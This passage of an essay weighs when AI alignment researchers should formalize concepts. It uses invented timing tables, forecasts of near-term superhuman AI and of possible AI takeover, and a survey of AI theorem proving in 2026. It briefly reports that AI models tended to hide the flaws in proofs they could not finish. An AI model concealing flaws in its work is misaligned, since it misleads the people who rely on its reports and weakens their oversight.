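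Frank Shipman and Catherine Marshall reached a similar view in *Formality Considered Harmful* (1999), which discusses software that required people to sort their ideas into formal categories, for instance by marking each note as a question, a possible answer or an argument. Many users avoided the categories because sorting took extra effort, some of what they knew was hard to put into words, and they did not want to commit to a structure before they understood the problem. Shipman and Marshall recommended programs that accept informal notes first and help people add structure gradually. Their evidence concerns people using software, not scientists defining concepts, but the users' reluctance to commit too early seems just as reasonable in research.

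Gradual formalization could follow Carnap's example of warmth, from "warm" to "warmer" to temperature. Researchers studying agency might first agree on some clear examples of agents and non-agents, then try to say which of two systems is more of an agent, and only later look for a numerical measure. If they can't agree on the comparisons, they will have learned with little effort that a numerical measure would be premature.

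Waiting is also risky, because vague ideas can stay vague for decades. A good sign that it is time to formalize is that people understand a question but can't answer it without a definition, such as whether a continuous curve can fill a square. If everyone is still arguing about the examples, a definition will probably record only one side's view.

### A timing example with invented numbers

Suppose a field will take 20 years to solve a problem if it waits before formalizing. Formalizing now would save 8 years if the attempt sharpens the problem, lose 1 year if the formalism is idle, and lose 15 years if the field gets locked in. These numbers and the chances in the table are invented.

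| Result of formalizing now | Total time | Chance, first estimate | Chance, second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpening | 12 years | 50% | 45% |
| Idle formalism | 21 years | 30% | 30% |
| Lock-in | 35 years | 20% | 25% |
| Expected time | | 19.3 years | 20.45 years |

The field should formalize now under the first estimate, since 19.3 years is less than 20, but wait under the second. Moving five percentage points of probability from sharpening to lock-in reverses the decision, and nobody can estimate these chances that accurately, so a real field can't use this calculation to decide when to formalize.

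The calculation is more useful for showing what would make early formalization safer. If the chance of an idle formalism stays at 30%, formalizing now saves time on average as long as the chance of lock-in is below about 23%. Halving the time lost to lock-in, to 7.5 years, would raise that limit to about 34%. Doubling the time saved by success would help about as much, but researchers have more control over how hard a definition is to abandon than over how much time a discovery will save.

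The whole field also doesn't have to formalize at once. A few people could formalize while everyone else continues informally. If they succeed, the others can use the result, and if they get stuck, the others can carry on without it. The main risk for a small group is that nobody pays attention to its work, but an unused formalism does the least harm of the failures in the table.

### What a deadline changes

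Expected time is a sensible measure if each year of delay does about the same harm. But if a solution is useful only before some date, researchers should instead compare the chances of finishing by then. Many alignment researchers think they face such a deadline, because they need to know how to control very powerful AI before someone builds it.

Take the second estimate above, which favored waiting. To keep the example simple, assume that waiting always takes exactly 20 years.

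| Deadline | Chance of finishing in time by waiting | Chance by formalizing now |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0% | 0% |
| 15 years | 0% | 45% |
| 20 years | 100% | 45% |
| 25 years | 100% | 75% |

The field should formalize now if it has 15 years left, but wait if it has 25. Formalizing now would take longer on average, but with only 15 years, waiting is certain to fail. A deadline is therefore a reason to formalize early only when waiting would take too long and formalizing early might still succeed in time.

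Current forecasts suggest a much earlier deadline. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that, unless someone deliberately slows development considerably, AI systems will likely become such good researchers in 2027 that a company would rather rely on them alone than on the best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their most important evidence was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as in the past.

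*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other revised forecasts. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz also found many skeptics.

If the most alarming forecasts are right, a 20-year problem is in the top row of the table, where neither choice works. Researchers would do better to pick smaller problems they can finish, or to help delay the deadline. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or substantially slow frontier development, with an international agreement to follow. A pause would also change the best time to formalize. The field in our example should formalize at once if a pause gave it 15 years, but could wait if it had 25.

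Nobody knows which forecast is right, so researchers must consider several deadlines together. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a deadline in 2 years, a 20% chance of one in 15 years and a 30% chance of one in 25 years. Waiting then succeeds 30% of the time and formalizing now succeeds 31.5% of the time, which is nearly a tie. The reason to formalize now comes from deadlines in the middle of the range, which leave enough time for a quick success but not for a slow one. Expecting very powerful AI soon is therefore not automatically a reason to formalize now.

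A wrong definition can be worse than none, because the field may think it has an answer. Suppose a correct answer in time is worth 1, no answer is worth 0, and a trusted wrong answer is worth −1. With 15 years left and the probabilities used above, formalizing now is worth 0.45 − 0.25, or 0.2, if everyone trusts the definition whenever there is lock-in. If trusting a wrong answer is twice as bad, the value falls to −0.05, slightly worse than having no definition. People under time pressure are also more likely to trust a definition they have not tested well.

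### What AI proved in 2026

The strongest new argument for formalizing now is that AI has become extremely good at proving theorems. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) reported results on ten long-standing problems. By October, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) listed another AI result among theorems with computer-checked proofs, showing that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force.

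On October 6, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes a proof that five colors are not enough to color the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a color. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes another result, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. On November 20, Levent Alpöge released an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open question about prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

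Many of these proofs were cheap. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reported that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate very roughly that each result used $100 to $1,000 of computing. OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems, or about 11 for each one on which it reported a result. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each result cost about $1,100 to $11,000 counting failures, which is still far less than the cost of a year of a mathematician's time.

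### The case for preparing definitions now

*Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, a post written by an undergraduate soon after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, made an early version of the argument. It predicted that AI would be writing near-superhuman proofs in Lean within months. The author wanted the field to agree on formal definitions immediately, and each researcher to prepare a list of 100 to 1,000 questions, so that people would not waste the first weeks deciding what to ask. The author also wanted every proof checked in Lean, because AI models tended to hide the flaws in proofs they could not finish.

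The forecast was early by a year or more, but it was right about the direction. The argument has since become more detailed, and has roughly these premises:

1. AI can cheaply solve many exactly stated problems that the best mathematicians could not.
2. It reached this level before it could take over AI research, so for a time our ability to prove things about AI systems will grow faster than the systems' general abilities.
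3. During that time, researchers will be short of good questions, not of people or programs to answer them.
4. If alignment is hard, we need guarantees more than we would if ordinary training and testing were enough, and guarantees have become cheaper.

If all four are true, writing definitions and exact questions is now unusually valuable.

The results of 2026 establish the first premise. The second has weakened because AI research is also becoming automated faster than expected. Until recently, even the most aggressive forecaster among Lifland and colleagues gave only a 50% chance that superhuman AI researchers would arrive before 2029. If such AI researchers arrive in 2027, the useful period may last about a year, rather than the several years a commenter on the undergraduate's post had thought possible.

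After a few weeks of learning Lean, the undergraduate found evidence for the third premise. Nobody had yet formalized most of the objects the questions would mention, including probabilistic networks, computational complexity and Nash equilibria. The question bank did not exist because Lean lacked the definitions needed to state the questions. The student started a project to supply them, but it quickly became too large for one person. These gaps are the easier kind to fill, since mathematicians already have exact definitions of all three in ordinary language and only need to translate them.

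The fourth premise depends on what the guarantee covers. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) proposes that the computer check the answer and people check the question. This makes human oversight much easier, because the statement and its definitions may be short enough to read even if the proof is millions of lines long. But Miranda writes that "a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof at all," so people have to understand the statement very well.

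### The step from a concept to mathematics

Critics reply that the hard part is turning alignment problems into mathematics, not proving theorems. Researchers mostly do not know how to do this, and a better prover does not help until they do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a problem takes 15 years of finding the right definitions and then 5 years of proving theorems. A prover that finished the second stage instantly would still leave 15 years of work.

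The famous problems of 2026 did not have this difficulty. The Lean and Mathlib communities first confirmed that the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and experts in both Lean and number theory had carefully vetted it. Nobody could confirm a formal statement of "this AI is honest" in the same way today.

Even translating an exact statement into Lean can go wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0. Someone who forgets this will write a false statement, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will accept the statement as well-formed, though nobody will be able to prove it.

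Other statements are much longer. A recent attempt to state the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, needed over 10,000 lines of new code. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed so. This kind of mismatch is more likely with concepts that nobody has managed to define than with theorems that mathematicians can state exactly.

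Critics also doubt that alignment has many exact mathematical problems worth solving. They know of almost none whose solution would help much, and they point out that even physicists and economists have few whose solutions would excite them. Candidates include ARC's estimation problem and the question of when an honest debater can win, but these are only parts of the alignment problem, and solving either would leave open what we want an AI to do.

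Miranda is more hopeful and thinks mathematics could in principle express most of what we care about, including love. That may be true, but researchers would still need a way to choose the right definition of love from the countless wrong ones that mathematics could also express.

### Faster progress on the wrong problem

AI that makes theorems easier to prove may also increase the harm from a wrong definition. After Bell and LaPadula defined computer security, people needed years to build proofs and products on their model. With current AI, researchers could produce hundreds of theorems about a bad definition in a week, and the volume might make the definition look successful. If grants and careers then depend on those theorems, the definition could become hard to abandon before anyone has had time to object.

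People may not understand the results either. The day after the October release, Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years toward the Unique Games Conjecture, found much of its proof unclear. A September post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) had already remarked that mathematicians were using Lean to claim theorems before explaining them. This matters for sharpening because researchers need to know why a definition failed before they can improve it. Church's objection to Ayer was useful partly because it was two pages long and easy to follow. A million-line proof might show that a definition is faulty without indicating what to change.

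Better mathematics helps people build AI as well as make it safe. A theory of how training shapes a network's goals might also suggest more powerful training methods. Supporters of formalization answer that safety needs theory more, because developers can improve an AI's abilities by trial and error, while some safety measures have to work the first time. Safety does seem to need theory more, but developers could still use that theory to make AI more powerful.

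### Cheap proofs as a test of definitions

The best reply to these objections is that provers make definitions cheaper to test. Before they have the right definition, researchers can write down ten rough ones, use a prover to find out what each implies, and throw out those with unacceptable consequences. At $100 to $1,000 a question, 100 questions about a definition would cost $10,000 to $100,000, and questions about a new definition are usually much easier than famous open problems.

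Xena describes evidence of this kind for the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The company Axiom used AI to prove the theorem in Lean. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. The strongest evidence that the definitions are correct is that the proof worked, because if a definition had been wrong, the theorem would probably have been false.

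But that test works because mathematicians already knew what the theorem should say. It also catches only errors that make a statement false. If a definition of "secure" is so loose that every system meets it, it is very easy to prove that a given system is secure. Researchers therefore need to test whether a definition is too strict or too loose. They can use the prover to show that a clear example of safe behavior meets the definition, and to look for something clearly unsafe that also meets it.

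System Z, the insecure design that met the Bell-LaPadula definition of security, was an example of the second kind. A modern prover could probably have found something like it in minutes if someone had asked whether a system could meet every condition and still let an uncleared user open any file. Answering that question takes no difficult mathematics, but it had no public answer for 13 years because nobody asked it. Asking it requires an informal idea of what security is for.

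A prover is also less useful when the definition is consistent and has acceptable consequences but does not describe real systems. For example, more theorems about power-seeking would not have shown how trained AI systems behave, because researchers need experiments to find that out.

Provers could also make lock-in less harmful. When researchers change a definition, they usually have to redo the proofs that depend on it, which is one reason to keep a bad definition. An AI could redo many of those proofs quickly, although people would still have to learn the new definition and agree to use it. In the timing example, this would reduce the 15 years lost to lock-in, so the field could accept a higher risk of lock-in.

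AI provers are therefore a better reason to try definitions now than to settle on one. This suggests that alignment researchers should write many rival definitions, list examples that each one must get right, and use provers to eliminate the bad ones. Only people can decide which consequences of a definition are unacceptable, so their time will soon limit this work. If a prover finds 1,000 consequences in a day and a researcher can think carefully about 20, the researcher needs to ask the prover for the most extreme or surprising ones.

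### Definitions in standards and laws

Governments that want to regulate AI also need exact definitions, because a company has to know whether a rule covers its system, and a court has to know whether the company broke the rule. Governments often can't wait until researchers agree, just as doctors could not wait for a complete theory of depression.

But a definition in a law is much harder to drop than one in a paper. Companies design products to meet it, inspectors learn to test for it, and anyone who has invested in complying will resist changing it. The Orange Book required rules based on a definition whose gaps specialists already knew about. Companies can also gain by meeting a definition's exact wording without serving its purpose, so a definition that works well among researchers, who have no reason to exploit its gaps, may fail quickly once money depends on it.

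Lawmakers can reduce these problems by stating the purpose of a rule separately from the test for it. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, imposes extra duties on general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The number of calculations is easy to check but only a rough guide to what a model can do. The Act therefore lets companies argue that their model is an exception, and lets the European Commission designate models below the threshold and change the threshold without a new law.

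This is a sensible way to use a definition that will probably turn out to be wrong. But it depends on officials understanding the threshold's purpose well enough to notice when the number no longer fits that purpose. It also gives companies a reason to lobby, because officials who can easily correct the threshold can also easily weaken it.
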